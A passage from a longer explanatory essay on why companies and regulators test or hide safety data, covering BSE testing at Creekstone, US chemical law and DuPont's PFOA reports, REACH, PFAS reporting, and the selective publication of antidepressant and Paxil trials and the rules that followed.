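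By mid-November 2026, officials had found the virus in dairy cattle in 22 states. *New bird flu cases appear in dairy herds* (Hassanein, 2026) reports more than 1,200 cases since the outbreak began, at least 146 of them in 2026. The article describes these as cattle, but USDA counts herds. Officials missed many more herds in early 2024 than they are likely to miss now, so cases have probably fallen more since then than the reported figures show.

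Infections are still harder to count among workers than among herds. A dairy worker in Washington state died in November, the third American death from the virus. The United Farm Workers union believes officials are undercounting infections there, and says immigration enforcement is keeping workers away from health services.

### The meatpacker that wanted to test

Regulators, as well as owners, sometimes block testing. In 2004 Creekstone Farms, a Kansas meatpacker, asked to test every animal it slaughtered for mad cow disease (BSE), and the USDA refused.

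BSE destroys a cow's brain, and people who eat contaminated beef can develop a fatal human form. After officials found the disease in a cow in Washington state in December 2003, Japan, South Korea and Mexico banned American beef. Creekstone Farms, which slaughtered about 300,000 cattle a year, said it was losing $200,000 a day. Its lawsuit, *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2006), says the company wanted to test for BSE to satisfy its customers and sell beef abroad.

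Creekstone had already built a laboratory, according to Dodson's *Appeals Court Prevents Company From Testing for Mad Cow Disease*. But the manufacturer of the test kits needed USDA's permission to sell to Creekstone, and USDA restricted the kits to laboratories it had approved. Creekstone then proposed to work as a satellite of Kansas State University's approved laboratory. USDA rejected this too, calling BSE testing "an inherently governmental function".

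USDA had a good scientific objection. The test looks for abnormal proteins in a dead animal's brain, and these usually reach detectable levels only two or three months before symptoms appear. Symptoms appear five years after infection on average, so a calf infected at birth would typically test negative until it was well over four years old. Most American cattle go to slaughter before they are two, when nearly all infected animals would test negative. USDA used the same test, but mainly on cattle that could not stand or had other suspicious symptoms, whose results were more informative. It tested over 750,000 animals in a 26-month programme and found two cases. In 2006 it announced a cut to about 40,000 tests a year nationwide, far fewer than the roughly 300,000 Creekstone wanted to run.

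Creekstone wanted to test its beef because Japanese and Korean buyers had asked for it. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Creekstone Farms v. USDA* points out that the company did not claim testing would make the beef safer.

The large meatpackers opposed the plan. In public they made the same scientific argument as USDA, but in private they complained that testing would give Creekstone a marketing advantage, according to McEowen's *USDA Can Block “Mad Cow” Testing*. They feared that if Creekstone advertised its beef as tested, they would have to pay for the same expensive tests (Associated Press' *Court sides with USDA on mad cow*). But R-CALF USA, a group of cattle producers, sided with Creekstone.

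McEowen presents USDA's refusal as a response to the packers' complaints, though the department's scientific reasons could have led to the same decision. The packers were worried about unraveling, in which one seller's disclosure forces the others to follow. Unraveling gives buyers of space heaters accurate information, but with a test that almost every young animal passes, it would mostly have made beef more expensive. USDA could have addressed this by letting Creekstone run the test and restricting what its labels said about it.

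The case depended on a 1913 law that Congress passed after farmers bought useless serum for hog cholera. It gives USDA power over any "virus, serum, toxin, or analogous product" intended for treating animals. A lower court ruled for Creekstone because BSE has no treatment and the test works only on dead animals. In *Creekstone Farms Premium Beef, L.L.C. v. Department of Agriculture* (2008), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed that ruling by two votes to one. Judge Karen Henderson accepted USDA's definition of treatment, which includes diagnosis, and noted that the test helps the department trace the disease and manage its spread. Judge Judith Rogers agreed with the result on the narrower ground that the kits came from France and USDA has power to set conditions on imports.

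Chief Judge David Sentelle dissented. He saw no resemblance between a test kit and a virus, serum or toxin, and did not accept that diagnosing an incurable disease was a form of treatment. He wrote that USDA had gone "farther than it reasonably could in aggregating power to itself". He also questioned the department's fear of false assurance, since Creekstone only hoped to show foreign buyers that its beef was as well tested as beef from their own countries.

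The appeals court decided only that USDA had the legal power to control the kits. It sent the case back to the lower court, where Creekstone could still argue that using that power to stop its tests was arbitrary.

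## Chemicals: making the regulator show harm before it can ask for tests

USDA could order dairies to hand over milk because an existing law let it look for livestock disease. EPA had less freedom with industrial chemicals. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, it could make a company test a chemical only after showing some reason for concern, and it often needed test results to show that.

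Congress had meant companies to produce the data. The Act says this "should be the responsibility of those who manufacture" chemicals (quoted in Roe, Pease and colleagues, 1997). But that study, *Toxic Ignorance*, published by the advocacy group Environmental Defense Fund (EDF), argues that the Act's testing section put EPA in a "Catch-22", because the agency had to have data to show that it needed data.

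### How EPA could order a test

To require tests, EPA first had to make one of two findings, as GAO explained in 2005. One was that a chemical "may present an unreasonable risk", which took some evidence of toxicity. The other was that companies made the chemical in large quantities and that people or the environment were substantially exposed to it. For the second finding, EPA needed to know how many people came into contact with the chemical, by what route, in what amounts and for how long. Hardly anyone monitors a chemical that nobody has identified as hazardous, so EPA mostly had to rely on estimates.

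Either way, EPA also had to find that existing data were insufficient and that testing was necessary. It then proposed a rule, considered public comments and issued a final version, which companies could challenge in court. Officials told GAO that finishing a rule took between 2 and 10 years.

EPA did not have to prove harm before requiring tests. In 1988 a federal appeals court said the agency could require them if it had a "more-than-theoretical basis" for suspecting exposure at a level that might be toxic. But EPA had to document its suspicion separately for each chemical, and even for each test, well enough to defend it in court.

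Chemical companies thought EPA had enough power. Their representatives told GAO that the agency could first issue a rule collecting the data companies already had, and then use those data to justify a second rule requiring tests. EPA officials replied that writing two rules in a row was slow and expensive.

Few chemicals got through this process. GAO's *Toxic Substances* (1990) found that EPA had obtained complete test data for only six chemicals since the Act passed. By 2005 EPA had required tests of 185 of the roughly 82,000 chemicals on its inventory. That figure excludes about 60 chemicals that EPA had negotiated agreements to test, and cases where it dropped a planned rule because companies had already supplied the data. EPA's lack of an overall testing strategy, which GAO criticised in 1990, added to the delay caused by the law.

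### Chemicals already on sale

About 62,000 chemicals were in use when EPA began its reviews in 1979. Companies could keep selling them without review, and EPA had examined only about 2% of them by 2005.

A company that wanted to make a new chemical had to notify EPA 90 days in advance and include any test data it had, but more than half of these notices contained no toxicity data. EPA estimated the risks by comparing the new chemical with others with a similar structure. If the agency was worried, it could restrict production until the company supplied more information.

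This gave EPA some leverage. Companies withdrew more than 1,600 of 32,000 new chemicals, sometimes after EPA said it planned to require tests or impose limits. An official told GAO that companies often doubted they would recover the cost of testing. Makers of older chemicals did not face this choice, so a company with a safer substitute might have had to pay for tests while the product it hoped to replace stayed on sale untested.

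Even a well-studied chemical was hard to restrict. EPA spent ten years on asbestos and reviewed more than 100 health studies before banning it from almost all products in 1989. Two years later a federal appeals court sent parts of the ban back to the agency, partly because EPA had not shown that the ban was the least burdensome way to protect people.

### Measuring what nobody had measured

Roe and colleagues wanted to update the National Research Council's 1984 estimate of how many chemicals had no basic safety data. They randomly sampled 100 chemicals that regulators had already singled out for attention and that companies made or imported in quantities of more than a million pounds a year. They then searched public sources for a minimum set of health tests that the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, agreed on in 1990.

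Of the 100 chemicals, 71 lacked the full set. Over 90% had some test of short-term poisoning, but 63% had no cancer test and 53% had none for effects on reproduction. The margin of error for a sample this size is about nine percentage points. The gap was probably larger among high-volume chemicals as a whole, because regulators are more likely to take an interest in chemicals that someone has tested.

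The search could not find unpublished studies, so EDF asked two manufacturers, Dow and DuPont, to check its results for 17 of their own chemicals. They agreed with the results for 15. Dow had private studies of one of the others, and DuPont identified a published study that the search had missed.

In 1998 EPA did its own count, checking 2,863 high-volume chemicals for six types of data, including effects on wildlife and how a chemical behaves in the environment. Only 7% had all six and 43% had none, according to EPA's *Status and Future Directions of the High Production Volume Challenge Program*.

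By then EDF had started to shame companies into testing. In 1997 it wrote to the heads of the 100 largest chemical manufacturers, asking them to complete the basic tests by 2000. That December it ran advertisements in USA Today naming eleven companies that had agreed and six that had refused, under the headline "Santa Isn't The Only One Making Two Lists" (Environmental Defense Fund's *Eleven Major Chemical Makers Agree to Health Tests; Some Refuse* (1997)).

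In October 1998 EPA launched a voluntary programme, the High Production Volume Challenge, with EDF and the industry's main trade association. Companies would "sponsor" chemicals by publishing the basic data and filling any gaps. By July 2004 they had sponsored 2,222 chemicals, far more than EPA had covered with test rules in nearly three decades. Another 330 had no sponsor.

Much of the missing information already existed. Of about 11,600 existing studies that companies submitted, 59% had never been public. Companies proposed new tests for fewer than 10% of the data points, and covered the rest with existing studies or with estimates based on similar chemicals. The earlier counts had therefore measured what the public could find out, which was much less than companies knew. The unpublished studies did not necessarily show harm. The Act required companies to report evidence of substantial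 risk, but they generally had no duty to send EPA a study that found nothing wrong.

Because the programme was voluntary, EPA did not have to make the findings that a test rule required. For the same reason, it could do little if a company sent poor data or none, as Environmental Defense Fund's *High Hopes, Low Marks* points out.

### What DuPont knew about PFOA

When DuPont checked its chemicals for the 1997 study, it had already spent 16 years, according to EPA, withholding evidence about PFOA that the Act required it to report. The company had used PFOA, also called C8, since 1951 to make Teflon products at a plant near Parkersburg, West Virginia.

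In 1981 DuPont found PFOA in the blood of pregnant workers at the plant, and found that at least one had passed it to her fetus. That year the company decided to keep women of childbearing age away from the chemical, according to *The Devil they Knew*, a study of internal documents from DuPont and 3M. The documents also show that both companies knew by 1970 that PFOA was "highly toxic" when inhaled.

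DuPont then found the chemical in local drinking water. It had set its own community safety guideline of one part per billion, and by 1987 it understood that water in nearby homes exceeded this. In 1997, under the terms of a waste permit, EPA asked the company for "known toxicological information" about PFOA. DuPont replied but left out the 1981 blood results.

EPA learned of them from Robert Bilott, a lawyer who represented residents in a class action over their drinking water. He obtained DuPont's internal documents through the lawsuit and sent copies to EPA in March 2001. EPA filed a complaint against DuPont in July 2004 (EPA 2004), and two months later Bilott sent blood results from twelve people who lived near the plant. Their PFOA levels ranged from 15.7 to 128 parts per billion, compared with a national average of about 5.

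DuPont argued that the human data merely confirmed results from laboratory animals that it had already given EPA. EPA considered the human data highly significant because it had no human data of its own showing that PFOA could pass from mother to fetus.

The law allowed a fine of 25,000 dollars for each day a company failed to report, rising to 27,500 dollars from 1997. For the blood results alone, that came to 183.8 million dollars. But the agency might have won less in court, according to a memo on the case that EPA (2013) later put online.

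| If a judge decided that | Maximum fine for withholding the 1981 blood results |
|---|---|
| EPA could collect the full daily fine for the whole period | $183.8 million |
| EPA could collect it only for the five years before its complaint | $16.6 million |
| The silence had not directly disrupted EPA's work, which cut the daily fine to a thirtieth | $6.1 million |
| The five-year time limit ruled out the charge altogether | $0 |

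EPA had also weakened its own case on the drinking water. In the 1990s it ran a programme that let companies settle past failures to report, but the programme's terms left some doubt about what companies still had to disclose. The judge said she was having "great difficulty making sense" of one of the documents.

In December 2005 DuPont agreed to pay a $10.25 million fine and to spend another $6.25 million on research and school science projects. It did not admit guilt or liability, according to the Los Angeles Times' *DuPont Settles Charges That It Hid Toxic Risk Data*. EPA (2005) called the fine the largest civil administrative penalty it had ever won under an environmental law. The fine comes to about $1,400 for each of the 7,204 days that DuPont withheld the blood results, and it also covered seven other violations.

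EPA said companies had sent it many more reports of possible hazards since it filed the complaint, so the case may have deterred other companies from withholding them. It did not fully deter DuPont, which later paid $3.3 million to settle another case about unreported risks, according to the Center for Public Integrity.

The company had to report substantial risks, but it judged for itself which risks were substantial. EPA had no routine way to notice when it failed to report one. Bilott succeeded because a court case gave him access to the company's files, but somebody first had to suspect the water enough to sue.

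### Reporting releases without proving danger

In December 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The plant belonged to a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide, and the disaster made Americans ask what factories near them were storing and releasing. In 1986 Congress passed the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act, which created the Toxics Release Inventory.

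Under this law, certain factories had to tell EPA each year how much of each of 329 chemicals they had released, and EPA had to publish the figures. Congress took the chemicals from lists that Maryland and New Jersey had already drawn up. EPA could therefore start collecting data without first making a case against each chemical, which a test rule would have required.

The Inventory made companies measure releases that some of them had not tracked. Dan Borne of the Louisiana Chemical Association said in 1991 that the size of the releases had "shocked a lot of the industry folks". Reported releases later fell, but that alone does not show how much of the fall was real or how much the law caused.

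But the law required reports only of how much of a chemical went into the air, water or soil. It did not require anyone to find out what the chemical did to people. Of the 47 chemicals in EDF's sample that appeared on the Inventory, 51% still lacked the minimum health tests. A chemical could be listed for one known hazard while its other effects remained unstudied. Chemicals with no known hazard stayed off the list, so the Inventory gave their makers no reason to look for one.

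### No data, no market

The European Union went further with REACH, a regulation that came into force in 2007. A company that makes or imports at least one metric ton of a substance a year must register it and supply safety data, and it must supply more as the quantity rises. The article that sets out this rule is titled "No data, no market". Europe had required basic tests of new chemicals since 1979. REACH also covered chemicals already on sale, with deadlines that ran until 2018.

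This shifted the burden of delay from the regulator to the company. In the United States, a manufacturer could keep selling an untested chemical while EPA spent years writing a rule. Under REACH, a manufacturer that does not register a chemical loses the right to sell it. GAO drew the same contrast in 2009, noting that European law generally makes companies provide the health data, while US law leaves EPA to obtain them.

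In the earlier example, a company that had to publish any result lost 6 on average by testing, so it did not test. If it would now lose a market worth 20 by not testing, it will test. If the market is worth only 4, it will withdraw the product, even if the product is safe. A rule like REACH can therefore remove some useful chemicals that sell in small amounts, which is one reason to require less of companies that make small quantities.

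REACH also made American exporters produce data for Europe, whatever US law required. Industry representatives had told GAO in 2005 that they would not object to giving EPA the same information they gave foreign governments.

### Cost, animals and trade secrets

Cost was the most obvious of several reasons for companies to resist compulsory testing at home. The OECD estimated that completing the basic data set would cost between 20,000 and 150,000 dollars per chemical. When the voluntary programme began, the industry expected to spend 500 to 700 million dollars, or about 180,000 to 250,000 dollars per chemical, according to Environmental Defense Fund's *Industry to Test 2,800 Major Chemicals for Health, Environmental Effects*. The final bill was probably lower, because companies needed so few new tests. Even the higher figure seems affordable for a chemical sold in quantities above a million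 pounds a year, but it could be prohibitive for a speciality chemical sold to a few customers for a short time.

Testing also kills animals. Bishop, Manuppello and colleagues (2012), who worked for the animal-rights group PETA, estimated that the voluntary programme could have used up to 3.5 million animals. It used about 127,000, mainly because companies relied on existing studies and grouped similar chemicals. Grouping works only if the chemicals in a group behave alike. Roe and colleagues describe a joint US and European study that compared predictions based on chemical structure with test results. The predictions were fairly good for at least one health effect and very poor for some others.

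Companies also worried about competitors. A notice about a new chemical can reveal what it is, how the company makes it and what it is for, and about 95% of these notices contained something the company had marked as confidential. EPA challenged only about 14 confidentiality claims a year, and companies withdrew nearly all of the claims it challenged. This suggests that companies could make a weak claim with little risk of being challenged, though it doesn't show that most claims were baseless, since EPA picked the ones that looked most doubtful.

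Confidentiality claims can conceal hazards as well as trade secrets. During the PFOA case, EPA found three rat studies from 1997 that it said DuPont should have reported. DuPont had claimed the identities of all three chemicals tested as confidential, so the public could learn that a substantial risk existed but not which chemical posed it.

### Why the industry accepted a new law

In 1996 the industry's trade association said the 1976 Act had "no fundamental flaws". In 2016 the same association, by then called the American Chemistry Council, supported replacing much of it. Congress passed the Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety for the 21st Century Act that year with large majorities from both parties.

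State laws had given the industry a reason to accept a stronger federal law. California, Maine and Washington all passed laws in 2008 on hazardous chemicals in consumer products, and other states followed. A company selling a product nationwide had to follow the strictest rule or make different versions. The weak federal law had once protected companies from regulation, but it now left the states free to act. Only Congress could override the state laws (known as preemption), and it was unlikely to do so without also giving EPA more power.

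The 2016 Act reflects this bargain by generally barring states from adding new restrictions on a chemical once EPA has found that it poses no unreasonable risk, or has regulated the risks it found. States also cannot add new restrictions during some EPA reviews. But they kept many of their older rules and can still make companies report information that EPA does not require.

EPA can now require tests by issuing an order, without writing a full rule. It no longer has to show possible risk or large exposure first if it needs the data to review a new chemical or evaluate an old one. It must also reach a decision about the safety of each new chemical before a company can start making it. Companies have to justify more of their confidentiality claims, and most claims expire after ten years unless the company renews them. The Act also tells EPA to reduce animal testing where it can. Companies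 that plan to send EPA voluntary test results must try an alternative to animals first, according to EPA (2020).

The law still does not require a minimum set of tests for every chemical, whereas REACH requires one for chemicals above its tonnage limits. EPA has to decide which data it needs and defend that decision. In 2024 a federal appeals court threw out an EPA order for a study of how the solvent 1,1,2-trichloroethane affects birds' reproduction, because the agency had not put enough evidence on the public record to show that the study was necessary. The burden of proof is lighter than under the 1976 Act, but much of it still falls on EPA.

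Manufacturers now complain more about waiting for EPA. Of the 19 that GAO interviewed for an audit that ended in January 2025, 16 said delays in reviewing new chemicals had affected their business, Manufacturing Dive reported.

### PFAS reporting in 2026

PFOA belongs to a large family of long-lasting chemicals called PFAS. Defence legislation for 2020 required EPA to find out who had been making them, as Kelley Drye's *EPA Again Delays TSCA PFAS Reporting with New Exemptions and Revised Deadlines* explains. EPA issued the rule in October 2023. It covers every company that has made or imported PFAS, or goods containing them, since 2011. These companies must report how much they made, what it was for, how they disposed of it, who was exposed and what they know about its hazards.

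Three years later, companies still did not have to file. EPA postponed the start of reporting in September 2024, May 2025 and April 2026, according to Faegre Drinker's *EPA Extends PFAS Reporting Start Date Under TSCA Section 8(a)(7)*. In November 2025 it also proposed to narrow the rule in response to opposition from manufacturers and importers (JD Supra's *EPA Extends Date for Required PFAS Reporting*). The proposed exemptions would cover imported goods, very low concentrations, impurities, by-products and chemicals used in research.

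Importers reasonably object that a shop may not know what was in the coating of raincoats it imported in 2012. But exempting all imported goods would also excuse companies that do know, and would leave EPA without a record of one way PFAS enter the country.

Under the April 2026 rule, the six-month reporting period begins on 31 January 2027 or 60 days after the revised rule takes effect, whichever is sooner (Clifford Chance, *EPA Further Delays TSCA PFAS Reporting Rule*, 2026). In late November, Bergeson's *What Is Happening with EPA's TSCA Section 8(a)(7) PFAS Reporting Rule?* (2026) was still discussing "potential next steps".

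States have continued to act in the meantime. Since 1 July 2026, Connecticut has banned the manufacture and sale of certain consumer products with intentionally added PFAS (Bergeson, 2026, *Connecticut Publishes Additional Information Regarding PFAS in Consumer Products Law*). Companies that sell nationwide face different rules in different states, as they did before 2016.

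## Medicines: running the trials and publishing the good ones

Unlike chemical companies, drug companies could not avoid testing their products. By the 1960s, US law required them to show that a new medicine was safe and effective before they sold it, so they ran trials and sent the results to the Food and Drug Administration. But they did not have to share those results with doctors, so a company could publish only the trials that favoured its drug, a practice known as selective publication.

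### Two disasters and two laws

In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee wanted to sell sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, as a liquid. Its chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, which is poisonous, and the company shipped the "elixir" without checking whether it was toxic. It killed more than 100 people, many of them children. No law required a safety test. The FDA could seize the product only because the word "elixir" implied that it contained alcohol, which it did not. The next year Congress passed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which made companies send the FDA evidence of safety before they sold a new drug.

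Thalidomide, a sedative that a West German company began selling in 1957, caused severe limb defects in thousands of babies whose mothers took it during pregnancy. Few of the babies were American, because Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, kept asking for better evidence of safety and never approved the drug. The scandal still helped revive a struggling drug bill in Congress. Under the 1962 amendments, companies also had to prove in well-controlled studies that a drug worked, and wait for the FDA's approval before selling it.

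Neither law required companies to publish their trials. In 2004 the FDA still treated trial data as private property. It released summaries when it approved a drug, but not when it rejected a drug or a new use for one, according to CBS News' *NY State Sues Drug Giant*.

### Comparing the FDA's files with the journals

A researcher needs a list of all the trials to find out what is missing from medical journals. The FDA has one for each drug it approves, because companies must register a trial with the agency if they intend to use it in an application. They must also specify in advance the main outcome they will measure, so they cannot pick the most favorable one afterwards.

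*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) used these files to check the published record of 12 antidepressants. The files covered 74 trials with 12,564 patients. The researchers looked for a journal article about each trial and contacted the manufacturer when they found none.

| FDA's judgement of the trial | Trials | Published, in agreement with the FDA | Published as positive, contrary to the FDA | Not published |
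|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |

A doctor who read every article would have found 51 trials, 48 of them (94%) reported as positive. The FDA considered 38 of the 74 trials positive (51%). In the 11 trials that articles presented as successes but the FDA did not consider positive, the drug had not clearly beaten a placebo on the main outcome. The articles highlighted another result instead, and nine of them left out the original main outcome.

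All 12 drugs worked better than a placebo, but by less than the journal articles indicated. Researchers often express a drug's benefit as an effect size, which is the difference between the average results on the drug and on the placebo, divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much patients' results vary). The average effect size was 0.41 in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA's files. On a depression scale with a standard deviation of 8 points, for example, the benefit would be about 3.3 points based on the journals and 2.5 based on the full evidence.

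So many failures are unsurprising. A typical trial had about 150 patients. If half take a drug with an effect size of 0.31 and half take a placebo, the trial will miss the usual threshold for statistical significance about half the time. One failed trial is therefore weak evidence against a drug. But if nearly every published trial of such a drug succeeds, some failed trials probably went unpublished.

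Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had held back the missing trials or journals had rejected them. They also excluded articles that covered several trials at once, so they probably counted some trials with published results as unpublished. The problem extends beyond antidepressants. *Reporting bias in medical research*, a 2010 review, gives examples from 40 medical conditions.

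### A registry built for patients

Congress had already required companies to list some trials publicly, but mainly to help patients. Pharmaceutical Executive's *publish or perish* recounts that in the late 1990s, people with life-threatening illnesses wanted to find trials they could join. A 1997 law therefore created a public registry of drug trials for serious or life-threatening conditions. The National Institutes of Health, the government's medical research agency, opened it in 2000 as ClinicalTrials.gov.

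The law did not require companies to post results and provided no way to make them register trials, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Developing a National Registry of Pharmacologic and Biologic Clinical Trials* (2006). Many companies did not register. *Clinical Trials Reporting and Publication* (Williams, 2005), a report for Congress, cites an FDA analysis that found only 48% of cancer drug trials on the registry in 2002. For some other serious diseases, a preliminary review put the share below 10%. Some companies that did register a trial entered "investigational drug" instead of the drug's name, which made the entry useless to anyone searching for that drug.

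### New York sues over Paxil

GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) sold the antidepressant paroxetine in the United States as Paxil. The FDA had approved it only for adults, but doctors may prescribe an approved drug for other uses. They wrote about 2.1 million paroxetine prescriptions for children and adolescents in 2002, according to the New York Attorney General's *Complaint* against the company.

GSK had run three placebo-controlled trials of paroxetine in young people with depression. Trial 377 found no significant benefit on any measure. In trial 701, patients taking the placebo did better on the main measure. Trial 329 failed on both main measures, although paroxetine did better than placebo on three of five secondary measures and on one added later. Across the three trials, behaviour possibly related to suicide was about twice as common among patients taking paroxetine as among those taking placebo.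 GSK had recorded it as "emotional lability", a category that also included crying and mood swings.

Only trial 329 appeared in a journal. The 2001 article concluded that paroxetine was "generally well tolerated and effective" for adolescents with major depression. In early 2004 the Canadian Medical Association's journal reported on a confidential 1998 company document (CMAJ, 2004). In it, staff advised against admitting that the trials had failed to show a benefit, because they considered such an admission "commercially unacceptable". A GSK spokeswoman said the document drew an inappropriate conclusion and was inconsistent with the facts.

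GSK submitted all three trials to regulators in 2002, when it applied to sell paroxetine for children with obsessive compulsive disorder. In June 2003 British regulators advised against using the drug for depression in under-18s, and the FDA made a similar recommendation nine days later. GSK wrote to British doctors that its trials had failed to show a benefit. According to the complaint, it did not tell American doctors this.

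Eliot Spitzer, New York's attorney general, sued GSK on 2 June 2004. No law required the company to publish these trials, so he used a state law against persistent fraud in business, which covers hiding an important fact. He argued that GSK had misled doctors by promoting the favourable results from trial 329 and concealing the other trials.

GSK replied that it had given all its paediatric studies to regulators and had communicated the data publicly. The law firm Reed Smith's *Food and Drug Journal* (2005) points out that the company had presented the available negative results at medical conventions. This weakens the charge of complete concealment. But a doctor who missed a 1999 convention would have been unlikely to hear about trial 377, whereas anyone could look up the article on trial 329.

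GSK posted summaries of nine paediatric studies on its website 12 days after the lawsuit began, according to Psychiatric News' *Drug Maker Charged With Fraud Over Paxil Marketing* (2004). It settled in August, so no court decided whether it had committed fraud. It agreed to pay $2.5 million, a small sum compared with the $55 million it earned in 2002 from paroxetine prescriptions for young people with mood disorders. It also promised to disclose its trials, which mattered more than the payment. Kondro (2004), in *New standard of disclosure set*, reports that GSK had to keep an online register for ten years, covering all trials it had sponsored since 27 December 2000. It had to post results within ten months of a drug going on sale.

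The Los Angeles Times' *Glaxo to Disclose All Drug Studies* described GSK as the first major drug maker to agree to such disclosure. The company told CBS News that the fraud charge was unfounded and that it had been working on its disclosure policy for months before the lawsuit. That may be true, but the settlement gave New York a way to hold the company to the policy.

### The journal editors' rule

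Spitzer's settlement bound one company, but journal editors could influence every company that wanted to publish. Doctors rely on leading journals when deciding what to prescribe, and an article there is more persuasive than a company's brochure. In September 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors' *Clinical Trial Registration* announced a rule for 11 journals, including the New England Journal of Medicine and The Lancet. The journals would consider a trial for publication only if its sponsor or researchers had registered it publicly before enrolling the first patient. The rule applied to trials that began enrolling after 1 July 2005, and researchers had until 13 September 2005 to register older ones.

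The editors had already been working on their own proposal since at least June, before GSK settled with Spitzer, according to KFF Health News' *GlaxoSmithKline To Create Web Site To List Results of All Clinical Trials*.

The rule was effective because companies had to register before they knew the result. A company that kept a trial secret could not publish it in these journals if the drug succeeded. Once a trial was registered, outsiders could see it and ask what had happened, even if the drug failed. In the space heater example, some companies could hide bad results because buyers did not know who had run a test. Registration removes that uncertainty. It also records the main outcome the trial will measure, so readers can check whether the eventual article has replaced it with a more flattering one.

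But the editors did not require anyone to post results. A company could still register a trial, dislike the outcome and publish nothing. Journals were partly responsible for such gaps, since the editors admitted they were less enthusiastic about trials with negative or unclear results.

Even so, the rule "dramatically increased" registration, according to Boston University's *Historical Highlights of ClinicalTrials.gov* (2019). The National Academies' *Challenges for the FDA* (2007) reports that ClinicalTrials.gov was receiving an average of 923 new trials a month by 2006. The 1997 law had covered some of these trials for years, but companies had faced few consequences for ignoring it.

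### Merck withdraws Vioxx

On 30 September 2004 Merck withdrew Vioxx, a painkiller that millions of people had taken. The company had been testing whether the drug could prevent bowel growths from returning. In the trial, patients taking it had about twice the rate of heart attacks, strokes and similar events as those taking a placebo.

A trial published in the New England Journal of Medicine in 2000 had already found more heart attacks with Vioxx than with naproxen, an older painkiller, but Merck argued that naproxen protected the heart. In 2005 the journal's editors said the article had left out three heart attacks among patients taking Vioxx.

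Unlike GSK's trials 377 and 701, this trial had appeared in a leading journal, so everybody already knew what a registry would have shown, that it existed. Fuller results would have helped doctors judge the risk, but ruling out Merck's explanation took a trial against a placebo. Vioxx was relevant to both questions that Williams describes Congress as asking after the scandals of 2004: whether companies should publish all their trial data, and whether the FDA was monitoring drugs well enough once they were on sale.

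### Voluntary databases and the industry's objections

PhRMA, the main US drug industry association, was at first sceptical about public reporting but opened its own results database in October 2004. By June 2005, 23 companies had posted results for 79 drugs, out of more than 10,000 approved in the United States. That comparison is a little unfair, because the database covered only trials completed after October 2002 and many approved drugs are much older.

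In January 2005 drug industry associations from the United States, Europe and Japan went further and promised to publish the results of all trials of drugs on the market, except exploratory trials, whatever the outcome. The Institute of Medicine says they acted partly in response to the journal editors. But publishing was still voluntary, and each company would check its own compliance.

Companies resisted registration partly because it could reveal their plans to competitors. The World Health Organization identified five items that a sponsor might want to delay releasing, including the treatment, the number of patients and the main outcome. This concern is most reasonable early on, when a rival might copy a promising idea. The editors exempted the first safety trials of a drug. De Angelis, Drazen and colleagues (2005) said in *Update on Trials Registration* that each editor would decide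 case by case about other exploratory research. For later trials, the editors argued that greater public trust would make up for the lost secrecy. They also thought patients who had taken risks in a trial deserved to have its results inform medical care.

Another objection was that people might misread the data. A trial of an effective drug can easily fail, so a patient who saw two failed trials might stop taking a medicine that was helping. The FDA similarly noted in 2003, when discussing paroxetine, that one trial without evidence of a benefit does not prove that a drug is ineffective. But selective publication also misleads people, usually by making drugs look better than they are. If companies publish every trial in a standard format, researchers can combine the results instead of relying on one trial. The industry's 2005 promise included summaries of this kind.

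In 2007 two researchers, Steven Nissen and Kathy Wolski, used trial results from GSK's register in an analysis that linked the company's diabetes drug Avandia to heart attacks. The FDA restricted Avandia in 2010, then lifted most of the restrictions in 2013 after a new review of a large trial did not confirm the danger. The analysis may have raised a false alarm, but it prompted a closer look at a widely used drug. Outsiders could not have prompted that scrutiny as easily if GSK had kept the results private.

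### From Maine's law to the federal law

In June 2004 the American Medical Association, which represents doctors, voted unanimously to ask the government for a national database of all trials and their results. Members of Congress introduced bills that year and the next, but none passed. The Institute of Medicine counted 55 bills in 20 state legislatures. Maine passed a law in 2005 that required companies marketing drugs there to register their trials and post the results, according to Sheehan's *Clinical Trials Registration and Results Reporting* (2008).

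Many trials enrol patients in several states, so state laws could have imposed conflicting duties on the same trial. As with chemicals, this gave companies a reason to prefer a single federal rule. Congress passed one in September 2007 as part of the FDA Amendments Act, which also overrides state laws on trial registration and results. The Act had a good chance of passing because it renewed the fees that drug companies pay the FDA to review their products. The fees were about to expire, and both the agency and the industry wanted to keep them.

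| Date | Who acted | What companies had to disclose | Why companies might comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Congress, after pressure from patients | Trials of drugs for serious or life-threatening conditions | Legal duty, but little enforcement |
| August 2004 | New York's attorney general | Results of GSK's trials | Settlement of a fraud lawsuit |
| September 2004 | Medical journal editors | Trials and their main outcomes, before enrolment | Access to leading journals |
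| January 2005 | Drug industry associations | Results for drugs on the market | Voluntary promise |
| 2005 | Maine | Trials and results for drugs marketed in the state | State law |
| September 2007 | Congress | Most trials after the earliest stage, and many results | Fines and possible loss of federal grants |

Spitzer and the editors could press companies to disclose trials without a new law, because Spitzer could keep GSK in court and the editors could refuse to publish its successful trials. By 2007 many companies were already registering trials, so a federal requirement was less of a burden. It is hard to say how much this influenced Congress, because the Vioxx scandal and the state bills added pressure at the same time. Turner and colleagues' study cannot have influenced the vote, since it appeared four months later.

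The National Academies published an estimate in 2007 that expanding the registry would cost the government little extra, but that a database of results would cost $10 million to $20 million a year. The new law required both. Sponsors generally had to post a summary of results within a year of completing a trial, though they could delay this for drugs the FDA had not yet approved. From December 2007, companies also had to certify their compliance when they sent certain applications to the FDA. Many sponsors later missed the deadlines for posting results.

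At first, the law generally did not require companies to post trial results for drugs the FDA never approved, so the results for abandoned drugs could stay private. Other companies might then have tested similar compounds on patients without knowing about the earlier failures. A federal rule issued in 2016 extended the requirement to trials of unapproved drugs.

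## Cars: warning signs held in separate files

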